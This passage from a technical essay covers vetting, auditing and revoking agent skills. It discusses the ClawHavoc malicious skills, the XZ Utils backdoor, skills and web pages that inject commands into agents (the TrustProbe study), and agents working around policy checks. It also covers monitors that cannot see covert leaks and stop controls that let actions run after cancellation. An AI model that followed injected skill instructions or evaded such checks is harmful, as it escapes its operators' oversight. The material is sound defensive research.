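A program's trust level needs the same protection as its code. Larsen and Moghaddam have the harness read a skill's trust level from a fixed, verified copy of the records rather than from files that agents are currently editing.

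Frequent updates make it hard to earn trust through clean runs. A program that runs once an hour needs four months to complete about 3,000 runs. If its author releases a new version every month and each version starts from zero, no version reaches that number. Carrying the old record over would solve this, but would also let an attacker build trust with harmless code and then add a few harmful lines. A reasonable compromise is to carry over the record when ranking programs by usefulness, but not when deciding what they can access.

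### Content that arrives later

A program's files can stay the same while its behaviour changes. Suppose the log summariser's instructions tell the agent to read the latest list of error codes from a web page. Whoever controls the page can replace the list with new instructions, and the skill's hash will still match. Jiang and colleagues list this among the main threats to skills.

The gate can save a copy of the page during vetting, add it to the package, and block the live version. It can do the same with software libraries by recording each one's exact version and hash. Some content, such as the logs, has to be live. The gate can't approve that content in advance, so it has to limit what the content can cause the agent to do.

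The model that reads a skill can change too. A new model may interpret the same instructions differently, so the record should include the model's version. After an upgrade, the gate could return written skills to shadow mode for a while, even if nobody has edited them.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known case of an attacker patiently earning trust involved XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. The project had one overworked volunteer maintainer, and other accounts pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and gained the power to publish releases.

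In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a certain secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in late March after noticing that SSH logins took about half a second longer than usual. The new version had reached some test releases of Linux, but not most of the stable ones.

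Jia Tan did more than two years of good work and so earned the power to publish code that millions of machines would eventually install. In the deterrence condition, the possible gain $G$ was enormous, and the honest work was probably worth little to the attacker except as preparation. No realistic period of good behaviour would have made it safe to give one person that power.

The attack also exploited a difference between the packaged release and the public source repository. The harmful code was hidden in what looked like test data, and the script that activated it was only in the release. Someone who reviewed only the repository would have missed the script. A gate should therefore vet and hash the exact package it will run, or build the package itself from source it has reviewed.

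### Starting again under a new name

Losing a reputation is a weak punishment if the supplier can easily get a new identity. Jiang and colleagues describe how the ClawHavoc attackers used 12 publisher accounts, one of which published 677 of the 1,184 malicious skills. Closing that account would have removed more than half of them, but at the time a new publisher needed only a week-old GitHub account.

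Miller and Drexler pointed out in 1988 that avoiding known offenders fails when offenders can easily take new names. Choosing suppliers with good records only requires preventing one supplier from using another's name, which digital signatures can do.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when people can easily change names, a community has to treat newcomers with some distrust, because otherwise a cheat could take a new name and lose nothing. Honest newcomers face the same distrust. To reduce this burden, Friedman and Resnick considered charging an entry fee or giving each person a single identity that they can't replace.

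The deterrence condition shows how much a probation period helps. If a supplier can return under a new name with full access at once, it loses nothing when the gate catches it, so the limit on $G$ falls from 45 to zero. Suppose instead that every newcomer spends five months on a probation that is worth nothing to it. A supplier that has to start again then loses

$$10 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + 0.9^5) \approx 36.9$$

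With a 50% chance of detection, this deters abuse worth up to about 18.

A program can change its identity even more easily than its supplier can. If the gate blocks a malicious summariser by its hash, the attacker can add a space to the file and submit it again. A good record should therefore count only for the exact file that earned it, while a bad record should also count against files that closely resemble the harmful one and against the publisher's other programs.

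## Detecting harm and finding the program that caused it

The gate can demote a program fairly only if there is evidence of what the program did. Suppose the company's agent reads a report from the log summariser and, an hour later, deletes a file that the accounts department needed. The report may have caused the deletion, or the agent might have deleted the file anyway. To find out, the company needs records from before anything went wrong.

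### What to record

For each run of the summariser, the record should answer four questions:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Which program acted? | The hash of its exact files, and the versions of the model and harness |
| Under which grant? | The grant in force at the time, and anyone who approved the action |
| On what data? | The log files it read, their hashes, and where they came from |
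| With what effect? | The report, any requests the harness refused, and what the agent did next |

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) collects a similar list from compliance guidance, which also recommends recording each event as it happens instead of reconstructing the record when the job ends.

One field missing from a record can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the summariser may read a second service's logs only after a person approves. If the record lists every read but no approvals, nobody can tell whether a read broke the rule, however many reads are listed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It also stresses the importance of recording blocked attempts and retries. In its example, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval. A log of only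 successful actions would show just the approved email, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had worked around the policy.

The agent also shouldn't be able to rewrite the record. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also covers the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the gate should sign the entries with a key that the agent can't use, or regularly copy the latest hash to another system.

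A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows that an auditor who reads only a party's own records can't rule out a violation that the party didn't record. It adds that agents often record their own approvals. The harness should therefore write the summariser's record, and the approval should come from a system that the agent doesn't control.

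A complete log also creates a privacy problem, because it may hold personal data from every task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this makes the log a valuable target. The company could keep hashes of the summariser's input for years and delete the input after a few weeks, but nobody could replay a run once its input was deleted.

Recording needn't slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed, hash-chained record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call in tests. But its records identify the component that made a call more reliably than they identify the chain of requests that led to it. For the deleted file, such a record might show that the agent deleted it, but not that a report prompted the deletion.

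### Three reasons to demote a program

A program may try to exceed the access it was granted, do harm within that access, or just perform badly. Each problem calls for a different response.

If the summariser requests the release credential, the harness blocks the request and no damage results. The gate should still suspend the summariser at once, because another attempt might get through a gap in the harness. Someone can then find out why it made the request. A program with no malicious code can exceed its grant by accident, for example by following a link in the log directory to a file elsewhere.

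A refusal based on the grant is a fact, whereas many monitors only guess that an action looks dangerous. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in one test but also stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the summariser made 100 calls a day and each had an independent 1.2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a day would be

$$1 - 0.988^{100} \approx 0.70$$

A rule that demoted programs after one such alarm would soon demote most honest ones.

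Harm is harder to detect when a program causes it using only the access it was granted, because the harness permitted every action. The summariser might leave a serious error out of its report, or hide customers' addresses in it. The company has to find the cause before it can respond fairly. It should also reconsider the grant, since demoting the summariser would not stop the next program with the same access from causing the same harm.

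Poor performance usually has innocent causes. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao et al., 2026) examined 125 cases in which a skill made an agent fail a task. Only two happened because the skill didn't suit the task. In 82, a relevant skill led the agent to get a required element wrong or leave it out. For example, an agent calculating net exports as a percentage of GDP didn't multiply by 100. In another 182 cases, the agent finished the task, but the skill more than doubled the time or the amount of text the model processed. The most common cause of the increase was too much checking.

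The agent should use a poorly performing program less, or stop using it. Reducing the program's access won't make its reports more accurate, but a program that nobody uses shouldn't keep its access indefinitely.

The gate should score performance and security violations separately. If the summariser steals data once in 3,000 otherwise good runs, its success rate is still 99.97%.

### What a monitor can enforce

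The harness enforces a grant by monitoring a program's actions and stopping any that would break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitor observes only the steps of one run as they happen, so it can't base its decisions on what the program will do next or what it would have done with other input.

Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

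1. The rule judges each run separately, without reference to other possible runs.
2. Once part of a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can put it right.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

If $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ means that run $\sigma$ is acceptable, the second and third conditions are

$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma) \text{ for every continuation } \sigma$$

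$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i]) \text{ for some } i$$

where $\tau$ is a partial run and $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$. Together, the conditions mean that a violation must show at a definite moment in a single run.

The rule "send nothing after reading a file" meets all three. The only history the monitor needs is whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program at its next attempt to send. The monitor must also recognise every way of sending a message, and Schneider notes that some may be buried deep in the system.

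The rule "Don't leak customer data" fails the first condition. Suppose the summariser always reports the same ten error counts, but lists them alphabetically if a certain customer appears in the logs and by frequency otherwise. Anyone who knows this can tell from the order whether the customer is there. Each report looks normal by itself, so detecting the leak requires running the summariser on two sets of logs that differ only in whether that customer appears, then comparing the reports.

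A monitor can still prevent some leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. If it blocks everything the summariser tries to send after reading a log, the summariser can't leak the log over the network, but harmless messages are blocked too. L3M's ban on network access after a step has read private source code has the same tradeoff.

"The summariser must eventually deliver its report" fails the third condition, because the summariser could always still deliver the report later. A deadline creates a definite moment of failure, but the monitor can't stop time passing to prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extends Schneider's analysis by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The monitor can only observe a missed deadline, but the gate can still use it as a reason for demotion.

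### Tracking where data came from

The gate can trace some harm with source labels like those in AgenticOS, which stay with data as programs copy and combine it. If ordinary code joins a line from the logs to a line from a stranger's skill, the result automatically gets both labels. Before a sensitive action, such as running a command, the harness checks the labels on the action's inputs.

A language model makes this much harder. The agent might read the user's request, a skill and the summariser's report, then write a command that depends on any of them. If the harness gives the command all three labels, before long every command carries every label, and the labels no longer help identify the source of harm. If the harness instead looks for text that the command shares with each source, it misses influence that leaves no shared text. Such influence may be common. *Demystifying Agent Skills*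 (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that skills helped by steadying an agent's procedure in 65.7% of cases and by supplying missing facts in only 4.5%.

*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents keep track of where an instruction came from when they authorise an action. The team used a tool called TrustProbe to study 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw and Hermes. TrustProbe first searched each agent's code for routes from a skill's content to sensitive operations, such as running commands or changing files, and found 1,566. For each route, it wrote a plausible skill containing a unique marker, installed the skill and ran the agent. A route counted as vulnerable only if the marker reached the sensitive operation along that route and the team, using harmless commands and invented data, separately confirmed a harmful effect.

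The agents' runs reached 1,150 of the routes, and 104 met the full test. Of those 104, 49 let a skill inject commands, 27 disclosed files, 22 changed files, five sent network requests and one injected code. All the agents used the same model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, so the counts might differ with another model.

In the main tests, the agents could act without asking for approval. Eight of the agents had approval settings that applied to 89 of the flaws, and 31 of those flaws remained exploitable under the strictest settings that still allowed unattended use. Some actions took a route that bypassed the approval rules, and the rules didn't cover others.

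None of the 11 agents could tell whether a command's arguments came from a skill or from the user. Three checked the text of terminal commands for dangerous patterns, but had no information about who had suggested the commands. Three agents did consider whether a skill was involved, but only to approve more. OpenClaw, for example, has a setting that automatically trusts programs included in an installed skill.

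Wang and colleagues also ran 633 real skills on the agents. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%), content from the skill travelled along one of the vulnerable routes. This can happen with an honest skill, which often supplies a command for the agent to run. But small edits turned 15 of the skills into working attacks.

A gate could use the marker technique for investigations. If the harness put a unique code in each of the summariser's reports and a code later appeared in a command, the record would link that command to the report. A missing code would be only weak evidence against a link, because the model might have reworded the report and left out the code.

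### Comparing runs with and without a program

Another way to find the cause is to repeat the task without the suspected program. Dong and colleagues tested skills this way, keeping the task, model, harness and starting files the same. They blamed a skill for a failure only if the agent failed with it and succeeded either without it or with a similar skill.

The team first found 665 suspected failures and slowdowns, and kept 307 after removing duplicates, cases with weak evidence, and probable test errors. A gate that demoted a skill after every suspicious comparison would therefore act on many cases that a review like this would remove.

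Chance is one reason. Suppose an agent fails a task 30% of the time whether or not it uses the summariser. A single pair of runs will show a failure with the summariser and a success without it with probability

$$0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$$

so about one comparison in five would wrongly implicate it. Repeating each version 20 times would make the comparison much more reliable, at the cost of 40 runs.

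Dong and colleagues also built a tool, SkillTriage, that uses a language model to explain how a skill caused a problem. Its explanations matched the researchers' in 111 of the 125 failures and 132 of the 182 slowdowns. But the researchers tested it only on cases where they had already confirmed that the skill was responsible, so the results don't show how often it would attribute a problem to a skill that didn't cause it.

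Removing one program at a time can also mislead when several contributed to the harm. If one program reads a password and another sends it out, removing either prevents the leak, so each appears fully responsible. If two programs each send the password out independently, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears responsible. The gate has to test combinations, and with $n$ programs there are $2^n$ of them, or 1,024 for ten programs.

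### How SkillsVote divides up a run

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for managing and improving an agent's skills. The system splits each run into subtasks before assigning responsibility. Each subtask has one goal, one main kind of evidence about whether it succeeded, and at most one skill. A new subtask starts when the goal, the main kind of evidence or the skill changes.

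Suppose the agent uses the summariser's instructions to find an error, then tries to repair the faulty server without them. SkillsVote would treat these as two subtasks, so a failed repair wouldn't automatically count against the summariser. It would also record which lines of the instructions the agent relied on.

Each subtask gets one of 11 labels:

| Result | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| Success | The agent saw no skill; saw one but didn't use it; or used one and also explored independently |
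| Failure | The main cause was the skill, the agent, the local environment, an outside system, or an environment problem of unknown origin |
| Uncertain | A person needs to judge; the evidence is inconclusive; or there is no clear evidence |

In SkillsVote, the agent that did the task assigns the labels. After the run, SkillsVote reopens the agent's session and gives it the test results. This preserves details that a summary would lose, but the agent has to judge its own mistakes. If the session included a malicious skill, the skill's instructions are still there and could influence the labels.

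SkillsVote uses the labels to decide what to learn, and only successes can change its collection of skills. If the agent labels a skill as the cause of a failure, SkillsVote keeps the label for diagnosis but doesn't edit or remove the skill. A gate would need a rule for demotion, and it would need to allow more than one skill per subtask to represent harm that two skills caused together.

Liu and colleagues measured whether SkillsVote helped agents finish programming tasks. When it built its collection of skills during the tests, it raised success rates by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points across two benchmarks and three models. The researchers also replaced the labelling and learning steps with a single prompt that asked the agent to write skills from its completed runs. That version tied with SkillsVote in one of the six comparisons and did worse in the other five. This suggests that the labels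 help the system choose what to learn, but the experiments didn't check whether the labels identified the right cause.

### Who is to blame for the deleted file?

Suppose the agent was short of disk space when it deleted the accounts file. The summariser had reported that nobody had opened the file for 90 days and that it was safe to delete. But the logs showed that the accounts department had opened it the week before.

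The company kept the logs and the report, so it can replay the decision in a sandbox. In some replays it corrects the report, and in others it requires a person to approve deletions. Suppose it runs each combination 20 times, and the person always checks with the accounts department first:

| Summariser's report | Agent's permission to delete files | Runs that lose the file, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
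| Original | No approval needed | 14 |
| Corrected | No approval needed | 1 |
| Original | Approval needed | 0 |
| Corrected | Approval needed | 0 |

Correcting the report reduces the losses from 14 to 1, and the report contradicts the logs, which is good reason to blame the program. If the summariser makes the same omission when rerun on the saved logs, the fault is in the summariser, though the rerun doesn't show whether its author intended the omission.

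The model also made a mistake. Given the same report, it kept the file in six of the 20 runs, and it could have checked when someone last opened the file. Demoting the model wouldn't help, but the company can instruct the agent to check a file's history and copy the file before deleting it.

The summariser's grant didn't allow it to delete files. The weak point was the agent's grant, which let the agent delete an important file based on one report. Requiring approval prevents all 14 losses and would also protect the file from a misleading report by any other program.

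One way to divide the responsibility is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It averages how much each factor adds to the harm over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Start with a corrected report and an approval rule, where the chance of losing the file is zero. Removing the approval rule first adds 0.05, and then introducing the bad report adds 0.65. In the other order, the bad report adds nothing and removing the rule adds 0.70. The shares are

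$$\text{report} = \frac{0.65 + 0}{2} = 0.325 \qquad \text{grant} = \frac{0.05 + 0.70}{2} = 0.375$$

They add up to the original 0.70 chance of losing the file. But they depend on what the company counts as normal, and they would be the same for an accidental bug and deliberate sabotage. In this case the company should change the agent's grant immediately and demote the summariser for its false report.

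An accurate report could also have led to the deletion. If nobody really had opened the file for 90 days and the summariser had reported only that, it would have worked correctly, even though a different report might have saved the file. The gate should therefore check both whether the report contributed to the harm and whether it matches the logs.

### Getting an honest program demoted

A rival can exploit a gate that blames whichever program acted just before the harm. For example, the rival could plant misleading text in the web server's logs. If the honest summariser quotes the text and the agent acts on it, the summariser's report will appear in the record just before the damage. Under the rule in *SoK*, one safety violation moves a skill down, so this incident could be enough to demote the honest summariser. The agent might then switch to the rival's summariser.

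A rival's program could also send the honest program a request to summarise a file outside the honest program's grant. The harness would refuse the request and record an attempt to exceed the grant. The summariser can avoid this by accepting only file handles, the remedy Hardy proposed for Tymshare's compiler.

The simplest way for a rival to frame another program would be to add a false entry to the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* assumes that an audited party may leave out an action but never records one it didn't take. A rival with access to the log could break that assumption, so outside programs shouldn't be able to write to it.

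The gate can reduce the risk by separating its immediate response from the summariser's lasting record. An unexplained alarm justifies pausing the summariser or withholding the suspicious logs from it. Before the gate counts the alarm against the summariser's record, someone should trace the input that triggered it and replay the run without that input. But if each alarm causes a day's suspension, a rival who can trigger one every day can keep the summariser out of use without damaging its record. In that case, it is better to block the rival's input than to suspend the summariser.

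The gate also can't dismiss every alarm triggered by outside text, because a malicious supplier could plant the text and blame a rival. Inspecting the summariser's code can help. A legitimate summariser may quote a misleading line from a log, but its code should never let log text trigger a request for the release credential. If it does, the gate should demote the summariser, whoever planted the text.

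## Withdrawing access and undoing damage

When the gate demotes the log summariser, it has to revoke some or all of the summariser's access, and someone has to repair any damage the summariser has done. Revoking access can take milliseconds, but some of the damage may be impossible to repair.

### Caretakers

A program that holds a capability can usually copy it and give the copies to other programs, so the capability is hard to take back. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, pointed out that even replacing a capability with a weaker one doesn't work, because the host has to assume the program kept the original.

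Redell considered several remedies. The host could search the program's memory for copies of the capability, but the program might move them during the search or have already passed some on. The host could forbid copying, but then the program couldn't hand a file to another program it calls. The owner could give the log directory a new internal identifier, but this would cancel every capability for it, including those held by honest programs.

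A caretaker avoids these problems. It is a small program that stands between the summariser and the directory. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, gives a version in under twenty lines of code. For the summariser, it would work like this:

1. The host creates a caretaker that holds the real handle for the log directory, along with a switch set to "on".
2. The host gives the summariser the caretaker and keeps the switch.
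3. When the summariser asks for a file, the caretaker checks the switch. If it is on, the caretaker forwards the request and returns the answer.
4. To end the access, the host turns the switch off, and the caretaker refuses every later request.

The summariser never holds the real handle, so it can't keep its access by making copies. Every copy leads to the same caretaker, so all of them stop working at the same moment, including any held by other programs. A request that the caretaker has already forwarded will still finish.

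Caretakers can also form chains. If the summariser uses a helper program, it can put a second caretaker in front of its own and give the helper that one. The summariser can then cut off the helper without losing its own access, while the host's switch cuts off both. Redell wanted everyone who passes on access to be able to withdraw it. His main worry was speed, because each access needs an extra call between programs, and he proposed building revocation into the operating system.

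An auditor can overlook a program that gets its access through a caretaker. A list of programs that hold a handle for the log directory would include the caretaker but not the summariser. Miller makes this criticism of a 1984 proposal to give security officers such lists.

### Membranes

Suppose the summariser requests a file from the directory and gets back a handle. The handle points directly to the file, so it keeps working after the host switches off the caretaker.

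A membrane closes this gap. It puts a caretaker around every capability that passes through it, in either direction, and one switch controls all the caretakers. The file handle reaches the summariser already wrapped, and so does anything the summariser obtains by using that handle. If the summariser gives the directory service a way to contact the summariser, the membrane wraps that too, so the host can cut off contact in both directions.

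Miller's membrane lets plain data through unwrapped, because nobody can take back information once it is shared. If one of the log lines contains a password, the summariser can still use it after the host cuts off access, so the company has to change the password.

### Leases

A lease ends access automatically after a set time, so unlike a caretaker, it doesn't depend on someone switching it off and the message arriving. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of shared files. Each computer could rely on its copy until the lease expired, and short leases limited the disruption when a machine or connection failed.

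The gate revokes a lease by not renewing it. If the host checks the expiry time at every use, copies of the lease expire with the original, and so does any access the summariser has passed on. But a long job that starts just before the lease expires may continue for hours unless the host checks again during the job.

A system can also withdraw access once it has served its purpose. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, which gives a coding agent temporary access for one part of a task. In one example, the agent gets permission to edit a second source file and loses it as soon as the relevant tests pass. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse access after it had ended, while a version that made the same grants but never withdrew them allowed all 10. These were controlled tests, so they don't show how often agents would try this in ordinary work.

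PORTICO handled one request at a time in these tests. Santos-Grueiro notes that a system handling several at once would have to check the grant again immediately before each action takes effect. Otherwise, an action approved before the grant ended could still happen afterwards.

### Skills already loaded when their signer is revoked

If someone steals a supplier's signing key, the gate may need to withdraw every program signed with it. Web browsers face a similar problem with the certificates that identify websites. A browser can download a list of revoked certificates or ask the issuer about a particular one. *VERA* (2026), a design for withdrawing access between agents, mentions both methods, along with credentials that expire quickly.

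One entry on a revocation list can block all of a signer's programs, wherever the copies are. It also blocks legitimate programs that the supplier signed before the theft. It has no effect on summariser code that the agent has copied into its own tools, because that code no longer carries the supplier's signature.

The list also has no effect until something checks it. Many systems check a signature only when they load a program, so a skill that is already loaded can keep working after the gate stops accepting its signer. Metere lists this as an open problem. In his design, the harness loads all skills at startup and then locks the set of skills and the list of trusted signers. The lock stops an attacker from adding a signer during the session, but it also stops the operator from removing one.

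Metere suggests evicting such a skill the next time the harness checks one of its actions, instead of letting it finish, but says this needs more work. One possibility is a second list that the harness would check before every action and that would accept only removals while the agent is running.

Evicting a skill while it is moving a set of files may leave some in the old place and some in the new one. If the supplier has only retired an old key, it may be better to let the skill finish, but if an attacker has the key, the harness should stop the skill at once and leave a person to sort out the files.

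A written skill is even harder to remove, because its text is already in the model's context and the model may keep following it. The harness must delete that text and any plans the agent based on it, or start a new session.

### Stopping the process

The operator can also stop the summariser's process. This closes the process's handles, but it doesn't affect copies held by other programs, helpers the summariser started on other machines, or requests it has already sent.

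The stop controls in agent frameworks, the software libraries for building agents, are less reliable than they look. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks. In every one, at least one kind of tool could still take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled. Whether this happened depended on details an operator might never see, such as whether the tool ran on a separate thread.

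Pausing had a similar flaw. Five of the frameworks can wait for a person's approval before an action, but all five let other actions in the same step go ahead during the pause. In 1,000 random workflows that Khan generated for one of them, LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with an approval request took effect before the person had decided.

Khan's solution is a separate checkpoint, SoundGate, that every action has to pass through. Once the operator cancels a run, SoundGate rejects the run's remaining actions. It blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each write. However, it can't stop an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

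*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how work can continue even after a careful shutdown. An agent places a job in another service's queue. The operator then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's access token, and sees the process exit. But the job is still in the queue, and a remote worker carries it out.

One method for revoking access first sets a cutoff, after which nobody can use the old permission to create new access. Each outside service then blocks actions that depend on that permission. Finally, the system accounts for every job that one service handed to another. If a service can't show what happened to a job, the system reports the shutdown as "indeterminate" rather than successful.

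In Zhu and Wang's tests, scheduled jobs still took effect after a cancellation or a cutoff alone, but not when the service also blocked them. The tests involved no real outside services. An operator can never get a definite answer from a service that can't block old permissions or report on its jobs.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an action has happened. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a purchase request that times out. Revoking the agent's permission prevents another attempt, but the shop may already have accepted the first one. Until the shop confirms the outcome, the system should treat the item as possibly bought.

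| Method | Copies of the access | Access passed to other programs | Work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker | All stop working | Stops, except for direct handles obtained through the caretaker | Forwarded requests finish |
| Membrane | All stop working | Stops | Forwarded requests finish |
| Lease | Expire with the original | Expires with the original | Continues unless the host checks again |
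| Revoked signer | Blocked at the next check | Continues unless the gate withdraws it separately | Continues until the next check |
| Stopping the process | Copies elsewhere keep working | Continues | May still take effect |

### How much a program can copy before it loses access

Suppose the summariser starts copying customer records at a rate of $r$ = 200 a minute. The company notices after $D$ = 30 minutes and refuses to renew the lease. In the worst case, the gate renewed the lease just before anyone noticed, so the access continues for one more full lease of length $L$. The number of records copied is then

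$$N = r(D + L)$$

If the company is equally likely to notice at any point in the lease, the average is $r(D + L/2)$.

| Lease length | Records copied, worst case | Records copied, average | Renewals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 18,000 | 12,000 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 9,000 | 7,500 | 96 |
| 5 minutes | 7,000 | 6,500 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 6,200 | 6,100 | 1,440 |
| Immediate cutoff | 6,000 | 6,000 | None |

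Shortening the lease from 60 minutes to 5 saves up to 11,000 records but requires twelve times as many renewals. Shortening it from 5 minutes to 1 saves up to 800 more but requires another fivefold increase in renewals.

Leases cannot protect the 6,000 records that the summariser copies in the 30 minutes before anyone notices. With 5-minute leases, noticing after 10 minutes would reduce the worst case from 7,000 records to 3,000. Limiting the summariser to 20 records a minute would reduce it to 700, even if the company still took 30 minutes to notice.

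The company can use a caretaker to cut off access immediately and a 5-minute lease as a backup. If the message to the caretaker never arrives, the summariser can still copy at most 7,000 records before the lease expires. If the company relied instead on a revocation list that its machines downloaded once a day, the summariser could copy up to 294,000.

### How L3M undoes changes

Cutting off the summariser doesn't restore a file that the agent deleted because of its report. In L3M, Eisenach and colleagues sort each kind of access by how far the harness can undo its effects:

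| Class | What the harness can restore | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing has changed | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Whatever was there before | Editing a file in the agent's directories |
| Agent-reversible | The agent's own state, though others may have seen the change | Saving a commit to a local Git branch |
| Irreversible | Nothing | Fetching a web page, or pushing code to another server |

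A tool is classed by its least reversible kind of access. A summariser that reads logs and writes a report to a file is reversible. If it also fetches a web page, it becomes irreversible, because the request may have sent information to the page's owner.

L3M can undo file changes because it keeps a journal:

1. Before a file tool changes a file, the harness saves the old contents in Git's storage.
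2. At the end of the agent's turn, the harness combines the saved contents into one commit and records the state of the agent's branches.
3. If someone rewinds the agent to an earlier turn, the harness restores every file that its tools have changed since then and resets the branches.
4. The harness also hides the later turns from the model, but keeps them in the agent's log for investigators.

Rewinding can therefore also remove a malicious skill's instructions from the model's context, if the agent first read them after the chosen turn.

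Eisenach and colleagues proved that the journal can restore a file's exact contents, assuming that Git returns what the harness stored. But Git eventually deletes old, unused data, so the company may not be able to undo damage that it discovers months later. Rewinding also discards the agent's useful edits since the chosen turn.

The journal records only changes made with L3M's file tools, so the harness could restore the accounts file if the agent deleted it with one of them. If the agent used a shell command, the company would need its own backup. Metere's design treats a file change as reversible only if the harness made it through a buffer that can roll it back.

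L3M doesn't require a review of every irreversible action. Under its default settings, an agent can push code to an approved server without review, even though L3M can't undo a bad push. L3M skips the review because a token has already limited where the code can go.

### What nobody can take back

If the summariser has sent customers' home addresses to an attacker, revoking its network access prevents only further leaks. The company can't make the leaked addresses useless, as it could with stolen passwords by changing them.

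People may also have acted on a false message. Suppose the summariser wrongly reports that a fault is fixed, and the agent emails a customer that the service is safe to use. The company can send a correction, but the customer may already have restarted a machine that depends on the service.

A self-improving system has a further problem, because it learns from what its programs report. After reading the summariser's false reports for a month, the agent may have done any of the following:

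- saved a note that a certain error is harmless
- written a skill that tells it to ignore the error
- removed the check for that error from one of its own tools

Revoking the summariser's access changes none of this. The company has to find everything the agent wrote after reading the reports, then everything it wrote using that material, and so on. Suppose that each week, affected material influences 10% of the notes and tools that were still unaffected. After 26 weeks, the share still unaffected would be

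$$0.9^{26} \approx 0.06$$

By then it may be easier to restore a backup of the whole system from before it admitted the summariser, and lose half a year of improvements. The company can reapply some of them, but it must first check that each one doesn't depend on the false reports.

Lessons can also spread between agents. In L3M, several agents can share a persona, a set of files that includes long-term memories. An agent can edit its own copy, and a person can publish the edits for the others to adopt. If that person misses a false lesson in the edits, every agent that updates its copy will get it, and shutting down the first agent won't remove it from the others. Shutting down an agent deletes its grant and those of the agents below it, but keeps its work.

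Damage is hardest to undo in model weights. If the company has trained a model on records of the agent's work, it can't find the weights that hold a false lesson and delete them. Researchers have developed methods for removing the influence of selected training data from a model, but it is hard to confirm that none remains. It is safer to go back to an earlier copy of the model and train it again without the affected records. The company can do this only if it kept that copy and knows which records to leave out.

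### Harmful programs that stay installed

When a registry removes a harmful program, the copies people have already installed usually remain.

Phones provide some of the best evidence on how long harmful programs last. In *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (2022), Yun Shen, Pierre-Antoine Vervier and Gianluca Stringhini studied detections by a security app with 11.7 million customers. Harmful programs stayed on phones for an average of 24 days after the app detected them and warned the user. The app couldn't remove them itself because Android gives security apps no special power over other apps.

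The 24 days are counted from the app's detection, so the study doesn't directly measure how long programs stay installed after a store removes them. These users also had security software to warn them, and people who get no warning may well keep a harmful program for longer.

Stores can also be slow to remove harmful software. Shen and colleagues found that harmful apps stayed on Google Play for an average of 77 days, and that some moved to other stores after being removed. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024), Sheryl Hsu, Manda Tran and Aurore Fass found that browser extensions containing malware stayed in Google's store for an average of about 380 days. Google can at least disable a malicious extension in people's browsers after removing it from the store.

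There seem to be no comparable measurements for agent skills, but the phone study suggests that a warning alone is a poor way to end access. A program that copied 200 records a minute could take 6.9 million records if it stayed for 24 days. With 5-minute leases, it could take at most 7,000.

Each time the gate renews a program's lease, it can check whether the registry has removed that exact version. If so, the gate should suspend the program until someone finds out why, since an author may also withdraw a program for harmless reasons.

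### Partial demotion

The gate can withdraw only part of a component's access. After the summariser's false report about the accounts file, the gate could stop the summariser from writing free text but still let it return error counts. The agent would keep a useful service but no longer read the summariser's advice about which files to delete.

To withdraw one permission without affecting the others, the gate needs a separate switch for each. Redell describes setting up several caretakers for one object so that its owner can withdraw different programs' access independently. The gate can likewise give a single program one caretaker for each permission. If one caretaker controlled access to both the first and second services' logs, the host would have to cut off both or neither.

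The gate also has to account for what the summariser can still do with its remaining permissions. If the summariser has already stored customers' addresses in a file that another program can read, removing its network access may not keep the addresses inside the company. If it has tried to steal the release credential, the gate should withdraw all its permissions, because a malicious program could misuse any it kept.

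Two administrators may each have approved the summariser's access to the logs. Under VERA's rule, as Zhou and Zhang describe it, withdrawing one approval leaves the access in place while another, independent approval remains valid. This makes sense if one administrator has simply left the company, but if the summariser has caused harm, the gate has to withdraw both approvals.

### Appeal and readmission

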